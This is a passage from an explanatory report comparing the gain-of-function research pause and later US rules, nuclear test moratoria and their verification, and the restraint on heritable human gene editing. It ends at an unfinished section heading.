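The government could only encourage laboratories without federal money to join the pause, and it is unclear how many did. Lipsitch argued in 2017 that the pause should have covered privately funded experiments too. According to Epstein, covering them would have required new regulations under existing law or a new act of Congress, and the same was true of every later version of the policy up to 2024.

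Whether the pause applied to a laboratory depended more on who funded the work than on where it was done. Fouchier worked in Rotterdam, and the Dutch authorities had no objection to his laboratory, but his NIH-funded projects stopped for years. A nearby laboratory with a European grant could have carried on. As the pause continued, some scientists wondered whether laboratories abroad would do the work instead, but nobody quoted at the time identified a project that had moved.

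As in 1974, researchers probably complied with the halt partly because they depended on NIH grants. The halt would have had much less effect on a field with rich private backers.

### Did it change the research or only delay it?

Collins said that NIH had continued to assess and fund some gain-of-function experiments during the pause, and that the new framework was "just a way of regularizing the process". Much of that process predated the pause, since the 2013 rules for H5N1 had worked similarly. The 2017 framework mainly let officials apply the same approach to any pathogen likely to cause a pandemic.

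The scientists' plans after the pause suggest that they had mostly been waiting for it to end. Fouchier hoped to resubmit the proposals that NIH had approved before 2014. Kawaoka's group had spent part of the pause using a system with no live virus to look for mutations that help a bird flu enzyme copy the virus's genes in mammalian cells. Now he planned to test how those mutations affected the growth of the virus itself. The pause had delayed this riskier step and temporarily pushed him towards a safer method, which was partly what the critics had wanted. James Paulson of the Scripps Research Institute, who was also likely to apply, planned to use weakened flu viruses.

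The three-year delay may have effectively cancelled some projects, though. Collins told *Science* that the 11 studies still on hold were "probably obsolete" and that anyone who wanted to resume would probably have to submit a new proposal, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Scientists had presumably answered the questions in other ways or lost interest in them.

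Whether halting these studies was a loss depends on how useful they would have been, and opinions about this hardly changed. Samuel Stanley, who chaired the NSABB, feared that the pause "may have delayed vital research" with lasting effects on the field, though he also thought the extra scrutiny could make laboratories safer. Lipsitch said that such experiments had "done almost nothing to improve our preparedness" and that a proper review should reject them. The two still disagreed after three years of deliberation and a 1,000-page risk assessment. The pause ended because the government had finished its procedure; had it been meant to last until scientists agreed about the risk, it would have had no end in sight.

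No one can tell whether the pause prevented an outbreak. Lab escapes with serious consequences are rare, so stopping 11 studies for three years would probably have had no detectable effect on the number of outbreaks, even if each study had carried a real risk.

### The 2025 order

The argument became more bitter after the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blamed on an engineered virus and others on infected animals. In 2024 the Biden administration wrote a broader oversight policy that was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an executive order that cut off federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether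 the older rules still applied in the meantime.

This halt was stricter than the one in 2014. It covered research on any infectious agent or toxin if the work could have significant consequences for society and might produce one of seven outcomes. These included making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and reviving an extinct agent. In June, NIH ended support for such work in "countries of concern" and in foreign countries without adequate oversight, and suspended the rest (*Implementation Update*, 2025). It would accept no requests for exceptions. Grant holders had twelve days to check their own projects for any such work NIH had missed.

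NIH and other agencies suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis may account for so many because research on it often concerns drug resistance, which is one of the seven outcomes. Scientists objected that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it fits poorly in a policy about catastrophic risk. Some of the suspended projects dealt with antibodies and did not directly involve a pathogen.

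The replacement policy was due in early September 2025 but appeared more than ten months late, in late July 2026, as the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, with no planned end. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, which were much discussed at Asilomar in 2025. Research that could *potentially* produce a forbidden outcome may still be funded, but only after a new independent body reviews it and advises on whether the ban applies. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five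 years.

The policy also goes further than the earlier ones in covering privately funded research. Any institution that takes federal life-science funding must check all of its research in the field, whoever pays for it, and report privately funded work of this kind every year. An institution that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, although refusing may count against it if it later applies for federal funding. A company that never intends to apply can ignore the policy. According to a footnote, stopping all such research by American organisations would need a new law, and the policy leaves privately funded research to a working group. Researchers may also still design a pathogen purely on a computer, unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved.

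Reactions were mixed, even among scientists who had wanted tighter rules. Lipsitch, by now at Stanford, thought the policy left so much to interpretation that it could prove either too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, saw it as an attempt to deter all infectious disease research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down several broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

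These objections are partly about wording. A project falls under the ban only if it could have "significant negative societal consequences", and the policy's examples range from a surge in hospital admissions to trade losses in agriculture. Under the 2014 pause, a flu researcher could tell from the name of the virus whether the pause might apply to her work, but a tuberculosis researcher in 2026 has to predict how reviewers will judge the consequences of an experiment she has not yet done.

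The suspension is still in effect. NIH told researchers in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until it had issued its own guidance and the new review body existed. Counting from the date on the policy, the government had until 18 October 2026 to set up that body and until 17 November to send guidance to universities. By early December, nineteen months after the order, there was no public sign of NIH's guidance. Departments also have until mid-January 2027 to publish their own detailed rules, so the suspension could easily run into a third calendar year. When it ends, some of the 40 projects will probably go to the review body, and any that meet the definition will permanently lose federal support.

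## How did nuclear rivals stop testing, and why did some halts collapse?

The US government could stop some of Ron Fouchier's experiments in Rotterdam because it was funding them. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had that hold over the other's weapons scientists, yet rival nuclear powers have halted their test explosions several times since 1958. The first halt was followed by the heaviest burst of testing in history, and the Soviet Union gave up a later one after the United States refused to join. The halt that began in the 1990s has mostly held, although the treaty that would make it permanent has never come into force.

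Countries test nuclear weapons to find out whether a new design works and what its blast and radiation do. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, eight countries have carried out 2,056 tests since 1945, including 528 in the atmosphere.

| Country | Tests | First | Last | Status under the 1996 test ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | July 1945 | September 1992 | Signed, not ratified |
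| Soviet Union/Russia | 715 | August 1949 | October 1990 | Ratified 2000, withdrew ratification 2023 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | October 1952 | November 1991 | Ratified 1998 |
| France | 210 | February 1960 | January 1996 | Ratified 1998 |
| China | 45 | October 1964 | July 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| India | 3 | May 1974 | May 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | May 1998 | May 1998 | Not signed |
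| North Korea | 6 | October 2006 | September 2017 | Not signed |

The tally counts explosions set off together as one test. It leaves out the 1979 "Vela incident", a suspected explosion that independent experts think was probably an Israeli test with South African help.

### The moratorium of 1958–61

Fear of fallout created the first pressure to stop testing. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb about 1,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust, and one of the crew later died. President Eisenhower was interested in a halt, partly because he thought the rest of the world saw Americans as "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". But his Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon wanted to keep testing, according to a history by the National Security Archive (2003), a Washington research institute.

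On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023) points out that the timing suited Moscow, which had just finished a test series when the Americans were about to start one. Eisenhower was angry but interested. He went ahead with the American series and had extra tests added in case he later agreed to stop.

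That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could police a ban. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. The day after they finished their report, Eisenhower offered to halt testing for a year from 31 October. His deputy defence secretary thought a halt would hurt the United States militarily, but his science adviser thought it would preserve the American lead.

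All three countries then hurried to test before the deadline. The world total for 1958 was 116 tests, more than twice the previous year's. The Soviet Union also tested after the deadline, on 1 and 3 November, but Eisenhower chose to overlook both breaches. None of the three tested a weapon again for almost three years. France, which had made no promise to stop, exploded its first bomb in February 1960.

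The agreement soon ran into trouble over verification. Some of the last American tests were underground explosions meant to check how well seismometers worked. In January 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser told him the results put the detection limit at around 20 kilotons, not five. The United States therefore wanted many more monitoring posts and the right to inspect suspicious sites. The National Security Archive writes that the new information was wrong and that the Geneva experts had not badly underestimated the problem. But it had already changed American policy. By February 1959 a senior State Department official was saying the Soviets would probably never accept adequate inspections, and that the aim was now to avoid blame for the failure of the talks.

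Soviet leaders saw inspection as spying, with some reason, since Eisenhower hoped inspectors would help open up Soviet society. Inspections would have reassured Washington, but they would also have shown it how far ahead it was. Nikita Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The formal moratorium expired at the end of 1959, though neither side resumed testing. *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (Eisenhower, 1959) said the United States was free to test but would give notice first, and would continue its "active program of weapon research, development and laboratory-type experimentation". Eisenhower had secretly approved a series of nuclear experiments for January, each releasing less energy than a pound of TNT. McDonnell thinks these violated at least the spirit of the moratorium.

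In spring 1960 the two sides came close to a treaty banning all but small underground tests, which a voluntary moratorium would have covered. They still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. The Soviets wanted it to last four or five years, and Eisenhower wanted two. Then, on 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, two weeks before a summit where the leaders might have agreed.

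President Kennedy took office in 1961 promising another attempt at a test ban. US intelligence told him that April that the Soviets had probably not tested in secret, because being caught would have done them too much harm. His staff remained worried, and one aide argued that the United States would gain little from testing but that the risk of secret Soviet tests grew the longer Washington abstained. At a summit in Vienna in June, Khrushchev threatened Western access to Berlin and insisted on no more than three inspections a year. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets would seem to blame.

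Khrushchev announced on 30 August 1961 that the Soviet Union would resume testing, giving the Berlin crisis as a reason, which the White House (1961) called a "pretext". The first Soviet test followed on 1 September. The United States resumed underground testing on 15 September, but it had prepared the series so quickly that scientists learned little from it. In the last four months of 1961, the Soviet Union carried out 59 tests and the United States ten. The world total reached 178 in 1962, still the annual record. Time reported early that year that a scientific panel had found the Soviets catching up in many areas. The side that had prepared to leave the moratorium first stood to gain from its collapse.

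McDonnell argues that rivals cooperate on nuclear risks when neither expects to fall behind, both are thinking years ahead and cheating is hard to hide. In his account, all three conditions weakened after 1958, and doubts about detection arguably mattered most. But he relies almost entirely on American documents and is puzzled that the Soviet Union proposed a halt while it was behind. Khrushchev was also under pressure from his own military, according to the National Security Archive. It is clearer that fear of cheating was enough to end the moratorium, which broke down without any known secret weapons test.

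### The 1963 treaty and the move underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, so they left those tests out. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Countries could detect these tests from a distance, so none had to admit inspectors.

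Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it as "deceptive to the world". By 1963 both sides had more reason to settle. The Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war, and China was nearing its first bomb. They still could not agree on a comprehensive ban, although they had narrowed their differences over inspections. American negotiators had come down from 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six, but Khrushchev would accept no more than three.

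The treaty worked well as a public health measure. A 2001 US government study estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States. The three signatories stopped testing in the atmosphere, though France and China stayed out of the treaty and kept testing there for years.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did much less to slow the arms race. American military chiefs had supported it only on conditions about further testing. Roughly 70% of all nuclear tests took place after 1963, nearly all underground. The National Security Archive concludes that the treaty helped the superpowers develop weapons because it made underground testing routine. A US–Soviet treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not come into force until 1990.

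### A halt the other side refused to join

On 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing and asked the United States to do the same. He argued, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986), that neither side could upgrade its weapons without tests. The Reagan administration answered that a moratorium was "not in our security interests" and that it needed further tests to check that its weapons worked.

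Gorbachev kept extending the Soviet testing halt, eventually to 1 January 1987. A secret proposal to the Communist Party's leadership, published by the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilateral Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), gave the reasons for ending it. The halt had been politically valuable, but the United States had carried out 23 tests in the meantime, and continuing to abstain "might cause harm to our security". The Soviet Union resumed testing early in 1987, after a pause of about a year and a half.

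The Soviet pause is one of the clearest historical tests of a unilateral halt, and its immediate result was poor. The United States carried out 18 tests in 1984, 17 in 1985 and 14 in each of the next two years, so the Soviet example made little or no visible difference. The Soviet Union fell behind, at least in the number of tests, carrying out 33 from 1985 to 1987 compared with 52 in 1983 and 1984.

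The halt may have helped in the longer run. While it lasted, Gorbachev let a private group of American scientists set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site, which Khrushchev would hardly have allowed. In September 1987 the two governments agreed to begin full negotiations on testing by December, with verification as a central issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Stage 16th Underground Nuclear Test Since Moratorium*. But relations were improving for many other reasons, so it is hard to know how much the halt contributed.

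### Stopping in the 1990s

The next round of halts began without a treaty. The last Soviet test was in October 1990, and Gorbachev announced another moratorium a year later, which Russia kept after the Soviet Union broke up. France suspended its tests in April 1992. That autumn the US Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton later extended. This stopped Britain too, since it tested its weapons in Nevada. China did not join, and tested seven more times between 1993 and July 1996.

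France broke its halt after a little over three years. Jacques Chirac, elected president in 1995, said his scientists needed a final series of tests to complete a warhead and gather data for computer simulations. Despite protests and boycotts, France carried out five tests in the Pacific that year and a sixth in January 1996, then stopped for good. No other country used this as a reason to resume, whereas the United States resumed within two weeks when the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in 1961. The United States and Russia probably held back in 1995 because they didn't feel threatened by French tests and because Chirac had said in advance that the series would be short.

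Meanwhile, governments had begun negotiating a complete ban in 1994. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and forbids nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. It comes into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine have not: the United States, Russia, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999.

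The treaty has had a large effect anyway. Signatories are legally obliged not to undermine its purpose, even before it comes into force, and all five of the older nuclear powers have declared testing moratoria. The only countries known to have tested since it opened for signature are India, Pakistan and North Korea, none of which had signed. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998 and have not tested since.

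### What seismometers can and cannot detect

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, which sends out strong compression waves. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other and produce relatively more shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Seismologists can usually tell the two apart by comparing these waves, often using recordings from stations in neighbouring countries.

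The monitoring network built for the CTBT can identify tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, according to the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organisation that runs it. That is a tenth of the size the Geneva experts hoped to detect in 1958, and about 3% of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The network has 307 working facilities out of a planned 337. Its instruments detect seismic waves, low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the oceans and traces of radioactive material. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

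A country could try to hide a small test by decoupling, which means setting it off in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. In hard rock, this might make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller, according to a 2012 US National Academies report cited in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026). A 300-ton test would then look like one of roughly 8 to 15 tons, well below the network's general detection limit. Seismologists might still detect it at a known test site, where they can compare the signal with records of earlier explosions and may be able to pick up a few tons.

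In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a decoupled nuclear test at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. China called this an outright lie. The CTBTO said its network had recorded two events, 12 seconds apart, that were far too small for it to determine the cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology institute, found a wave pattern that fitted an explosion but could also have come from an earthquake. Inspectors might have settled the question, but the test-ban treaty doesn't allow inspections until it enters into force.

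Some uncertainty is unavoidable because the treaty bans even explosions too small for the network to identify. How much this matters depends on what a country could learn from them. The National Academies thought tests below 100 tons would be useful mainly for safety checks and simple low-yield weapons, while tests between 100 tons and a kiloton could help improve more advanced designs. Conservative senators wanted certainty, which no monitoring system has offered, but Christian Herter, Eisenhower's second secretary of state, was willing to accept an imperfect system around 1960 because the risk of being caught would discourage most cheating.

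### Simulation, and weapons development without tests

Nuclear powers that stop testing still have to know whether ageing warheads will work. Since the 1990s, American laboratories have used computer models built on data from past tests and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Russia relies on similar methods. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) reports that the US secretaries of energy and defence have certified every year since 1996 that there is no scientific, technical or military need to test.

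This made stopping much easier for countries with a long record of tests. It helps newcomers less, so a test ban also protects the lead of the countries that tested most. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) argues that advanced nuclear states can maintain their arsenals without tests, but that a less advanced one would struggle to create an entirely new weapon.

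But simulation also weakens Gorbachev's argument that weapons cannot improve without tests. A startup is building a fusion plant in New Mexico that will expose warhead parts to conditions like those in a nuclear blast, according to a *Wall Street Journal* article reposted by nuclear-news as *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026). The plant is meant partly to check new designs, which the Trump administration has allowed again after reversing Obama-era limits. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and China is rapidly expanding its arsenal.

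Weapons development also continued during the earlier halts. Eisenhower said openly in 1959 that it would, and in 1961 the Soviet Union was ready to test within two days of announcing that it would resume. None of the halts stopped the arms race. Rivals gave up one method of developing weapons, which was easier once they had others.

### Did agreement stop the tests, or had the testers learned enough?

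The pattern of the 1990s suggests that how much countries had already learned from testing mattered a great deal. The two countries that had tested by far the most were among the first to stop, and France and China each finished a last series before signing the CTBT. The number of tests worldwide had fallen from 57 in 1984 to 14 in 1991, three years before treaty negotiations began. On this view, the treaty mostly confirmed a decision that the main testers had already made.

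The 1958 moratorium is evidence that rivals don't stop testing only because they have little left to learn. The United States carried out 194 tests before the moratorium and 836 after it, while the Soviet Union carried out 83 before and 632 after. Both sides clearly believed they had much left to learn, yet they stopped for almost three years. They could not sustain the halt once relations worsened.

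China's halt is harder to explain if the treaty achieved little, because China stopped after 45 tests, fewer than a twentieth of the American number. Rusten argues that China would gain more from a return to testing than the United States or Russia would, but is very unlikely to go first. India and Pakistan stopped after three and two tests. The political damage from further testing explains their restraint better than a lack of anything to learn, although both may also have decided that a few tests were enough to deter each other.

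The most likely explanation is that the United States and Russia had accumulated enough knowledge to do without further tests, and that the treaty and the norm around it then helped restrain countries with less data. The end of the Cold War came at the same time and made both easier, so nobody can separate these effects cleanly. Still, halts that depend on agreement alone have a poor record here, and the only one between the superpowers lasted 34 months.

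### Threats to resume since 2023

In November 2023 President Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia's ratification of the CTBT. Russian officials said they wanted parity with the United States, which had never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory and promised not to test unless the United States did.

On 29 October 2025, shortly after Russia had tested its new missile and torpedo, President Trump wrote that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions. VCDNP (2026), a Vienna research centre, notes that he might have meant more tests of missiles and other delivery systems. His energy secretary said within days that no nuclear explosions were planned, but Putin still told his military to draw up options for resuming nuclear tests. The United States also voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution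 supporting the test-ban treaty, and was the only country to vote against it.

The administration has since argued that its rivals are already cheating. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official who accused China, told senators in March 2026 that officials were still deciding how to carry out the order, according to Hudson Institute analyst Weitz. Any test would be underground. DiNanno argues that the United States loses too much by abstaining while others test in secret, which is close to the argument Kennedy's adviser made in 1961. Nobody has independently confirmed the accusations, so the evidence is about as uncertain as it was then.

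The United States has good reasons not to test. Experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected that if it did, other countries would follow and use the opportunity to catch up. Russia would face the same risk if it tested first. Either country might still test, because governments sometimes do so for political effect. Officials in Trump's first term considered a demonstration explosion to pressure Russia and China to limit their arsenals.

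By early December 2026, the order had not led to any known nuclear explosion. In September, Russia's foreign ministry called the order a direct threat to the moratorium but said Russia was still observing its own, according to the state outlet RT. Support for the treaty has grown slightly, to 188 signatures, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The last confirmed test was North Korea's in September 2017, and the gap since then is the longest since testing began in 1945.

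Washington was also pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites (Atwood and Winkie, 2026, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*). Rusten suggests that governments could install neutron detectors at their old test sites to show whether an experiment had set off a chain reaction. This would address the very small tests that seismometers miss, and governments could do it before the treaty comes into force. However, China, Russia and the United States would have to let outsiders near their weapons laboratories' most secret experiments, access of the kind Khrushchev refused.

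## How firmly has heritable gene editing been held back?

Researchers in several countries have edited human embryos in the laboratory since 2015, but only one scientist is known to have started pregnancies with edited embryos. He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced the first births in 2018 and went to prison. No country explicitly permits heritable editing. Unlike the halt to nuclear testing, the halt to heritable editing has no monitoring network, and a fertility clinic could break it without outsiders noticing. It has still held for most of a decade since the 2018 breach, although several companies now hope to end it.

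### How CRISPR changed the problem

Most gene therapy alters somatic cells, such as those in blood or muscle, so the patient's children do not inherit the change. Heritable editing alters an embryo, an egg or a sperm cell. If a scientist edits a fertilised egg before it divides, every later cell should carry the change, including the child's own eggs or sperm, so descendants can inherit any mistake too.

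Biologists could cut DNA at a chosen place before 2012, but they had to engineer a new protein for each target. CRISPR made these cuts much cheaper. A scientist orders a short piece of RNA that matches the target, and it guides a cutting enzyme, usually Cas9, to the right spot. The cell then repairs the cut, often losing or adding a few letters of DNA, which can disable the gene. If the scientist supplies a template, the cell sometimes copies that instead.

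Gene editing works less well in embryos than in a dish of blood cells, where scientists can discard the failures. The editing enzyme may cut the DNA in the wrong place, or the embryo may lose a large piece of a chromosome while repairing a cut in the right place. If the embryo divides before the editing is finished, its cells end up with different DNA (mosaicism). Scientists then can't tell from testing a few cells what the rest contain.

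### The calls for restraint in 2015

By early 2015 there were rumours that someone had already edited human embryos. In *Nature* that March, Lanphier, Urnov and three colleagues warned of serious risks and "tenuous" medical benefits, and asked scientists not to modify human embryos, even for research. All five worked on somatic editing and feared that a public outcry over embryos would damage their field, as Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reported. Lanphier also chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry group.

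A second call, *A prudent path forward for genomic engineering and germline gene modification* (Baltimore et al., 2015), appeared in *Science* a week later. Its signatories included David Baltimore and Paul Berg, who had helped organise the recombinant DNA moratorium forty years before. The paper strongly discouraged attempts to make edited babies while societies discussed the question, but supported laboratory research.

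The *Nature* call failed almost at once. In April a Chinese team reported using CRISPR on embryos that could not have developed into babies. The team injected 86 embryos, of which only four were shown to contain the intended change, according to CBHD's *CRISPR Update*. By September 2016 Fredrik Lanner in Sweden had edited at least a dozen healthy embryos to learn what particular genes do (MPR News, *Breaking taboo, Swedish scientist seeks to edit DNA of healthy human embryos*, 2016). In 2017 an American team removed a mutation linked to a heart condition (Blakemore, *First Human Embryos 'Edited' in U.S.*, 2017).

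The narrower request, to avoid pregnancies, became the common position. The first international summit on human gene editing met in Washington in December 2015. *On Human Gene Editing*, the organising committee's statement by Thrasher, Baltimore and colleagues, called it "irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use" until scientists had resolved the questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad societal consensus that the proposed use was appropriate. This was effectively a moratorium, though it was not called one. The consensus condition was vague, because the statement gave no way to measure consensus and named no one to decide when societies had reached it.

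### A budget clause and many national laws

The same month, the US Congress used the annual budget to forbid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to spend money on even acknowledging an application that involves a heritable change to an embryo. A company must apply to the FDA before testing a new drug or biological product on people, and can usually begin after thirty days if the agency doesn't object. Under the version in U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 37*, an application involving a heritable change counts as never received, so the thirty days never start and the trial cannot legally begin.

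This restriction is stronger than the funding pauses on gain-of-function research because it withholds money from the regulator instead of the researcher, so it also stops privately funded trials. It doesn't stop privately funded embryo editing in the laboratory.

The clause is also fragile, because Congress must keep renewing it. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, and the full committee restored it a few weeks later. Since the 2026 budget year ended in September, federal agencies have been running on a stopgap funding law that expires on 11 December 2026, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). A July draft of the stopgap from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) kept the previous year's conditions on the FDA's money, and the enacted version presumably does too. The full-year bill that the House passed in June also includes the clause,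 according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* by Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues (2026), so Congress seems likely to renew it again.

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues, 2020) gives the best picture of the law outside the United States. The researchers looked for laws, regulations, guidelines and treaties in 106 countries and found relevant documents in 96. They sorted those 96 countries by whether the documents allowed editing embryos in the laboratory and whether they allowed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

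| Policy | Laboratory research | Starting a pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly permits | 11 | 0 |
| Prohibits, including with exceptions | 23 | 75 |
| No policy, or unclear | 62 | 21 |

Four of the 23 prohibitions on laboratory work allow exceptions, as do five of the 75 on use in pregnancy. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 treaty on medicine and human rights, also binds about thirty European states and bans genetic changes meant to be passed to descendants. Many of these rules are older than CRISPR, so the halt predates the 2015 calls.

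The count overstates how much is enforceable law. Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explained in *Response to Levrier re*, a reply to a critic, that they had classified the wording of each text and had not tried to predict how a court would apply it. The survey also counted guidelines, which may carry no penalty. Until this year, Japan forbade researchers to return an edited embryo to the womb but set no penalty for doing so, according to Japan's science and technology agency (JST, 2025).

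### The births in China

He Jiankui, of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV usually needs to enter cells. Some people naturally lack a working copy and resist infection. On 25 November 2018, a journalist found the trial's registration documents. The next day, the eve of the second international summit in Hong Kong, He announced the birth of twin girls. A court later confirmed the birth of a third child.

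The medical case was weak. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm before fertilisation. The edits also failed to reproduce the natural mutation, and one twin apparently kept a working copy of the gene, so she may have no protection. He Jiankui had cited a 2017 report from the US National Academies to support his work, but that report would have allowed trials only for serious diseases with no reasonable alternative, and under strict oversight.

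Several American scientists had known something of his plans. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of a pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved and didn't want to hear more, but he remained an adviser until after the announcement. Scientists at Stanford had warned He against going ahead, and the university later cleared them of wrongdoing. None of these people is known to have alerted the authorities or the public. They apparently felt no duty to report him, and there was no obvious office to report him to, so a norm like this mainly deters people who care what their colleagues think.

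After the news broke, more than a hundred Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, the government stopped He's research, and his university dismissed him. Investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lesser sentences. China had forbidden the use of edited embryos for reproduction since 2003, but only in guidelines. It later made implanting them a crime under Article 336 of the criminal code, according to BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*.

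No other scientist has followed with a confirmed birth. The births are better treated as a breach of the halt than as its end, because rules became tighter afterwards and the most obvious imitator is not known to have gone ahead. That was Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist who said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for deaf couples whose children would all inherit their deafness. Russia's health ministry called this premature. Analysts who treat the births as the end of the halt will get a much shorter duration.

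### Should there be a formal moratorium?

The Hong Kong summit's organisers condemned He's experiment, but in the same statement they called for a responsible pathway towards clinical trials. Some scientists thought this was the wrong moment to discuss how to proceed. In March 2019, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on all clinical uses. Berg signed again, and Emmanuelle Charpentier, one of CRISPR's inventors, also signed.

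They wanted governments to pledge not to allow any pregnancies involving heritable gene editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, spent about two years discussing the plan internationally, judged the use justified and had broad agreement among its people. Laboratory research could continue throughout. The proposal didn't require a treaty, and each country would keep the final decision.

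Jennifer Doudna, CRISPR's other best-known inventor, did not sign the proposal. She preferred strict regulation to a moratorium, which she thought could last indefinitely and offered no route to responsible use. Her objection was odd because the proposal suggested a length and a procedure for what came next, though moratoria often outlast their intended term. Margaret Hamburg, who co-chaired a World Health Organization committee on the subject, also didn't think a vague moratorium was the answer. Her committee still agreed that it would be irresponsible for anyone to proceed at that time.

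A moratorium probably would not have stopped He, who had already ignored Chinese guidelines and deceived his own institution. But it might have made clear to the people around him that he was breaking a rule rather than interpreting an ambiguous report in his own favour.

Some philosophers rejected the case for restraint altogether. Gyngell, Douglas and Savulescu argued in *Germ-line editing*, a response to the stricter 2015 call, that unpredictability alone could not justify a halt, because in vitro fertilisation (IVF) also had unpredictable effects on later generations when doctors introduced it. The comparison is partly fair, but IVF doesn't deliberately change a gene, and He's results showed that scientists could not yet control the changes they made.

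Governments did not adopt the 2019 proposal as a common pledge. In September 2020 an international commission instead emphasised a route to limited approval. It said nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists could make precise changes reliably, and that the first uses should be for serious single-gene diseases. *Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Sherkow, Soni and colleagues) collected the views of about three dozen experts, who disagreed about what the report had left out and what should come next. At the third summit, in London in 2023, the organisers still considered heritable editing unacceptable "at this time".

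In May 2025 three cell and gene therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing: the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, and the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which Lanphier had chaired in 2015. Their main argument was safety, and they expected the necessary tools to be at least ten years away. Their members also had the same commercial reason as before to keep embryo editing separate from treatments for existing patients. The organisations could not bind anyone outside their field, and new companies were already forming.

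### Companies that want to edit embryos

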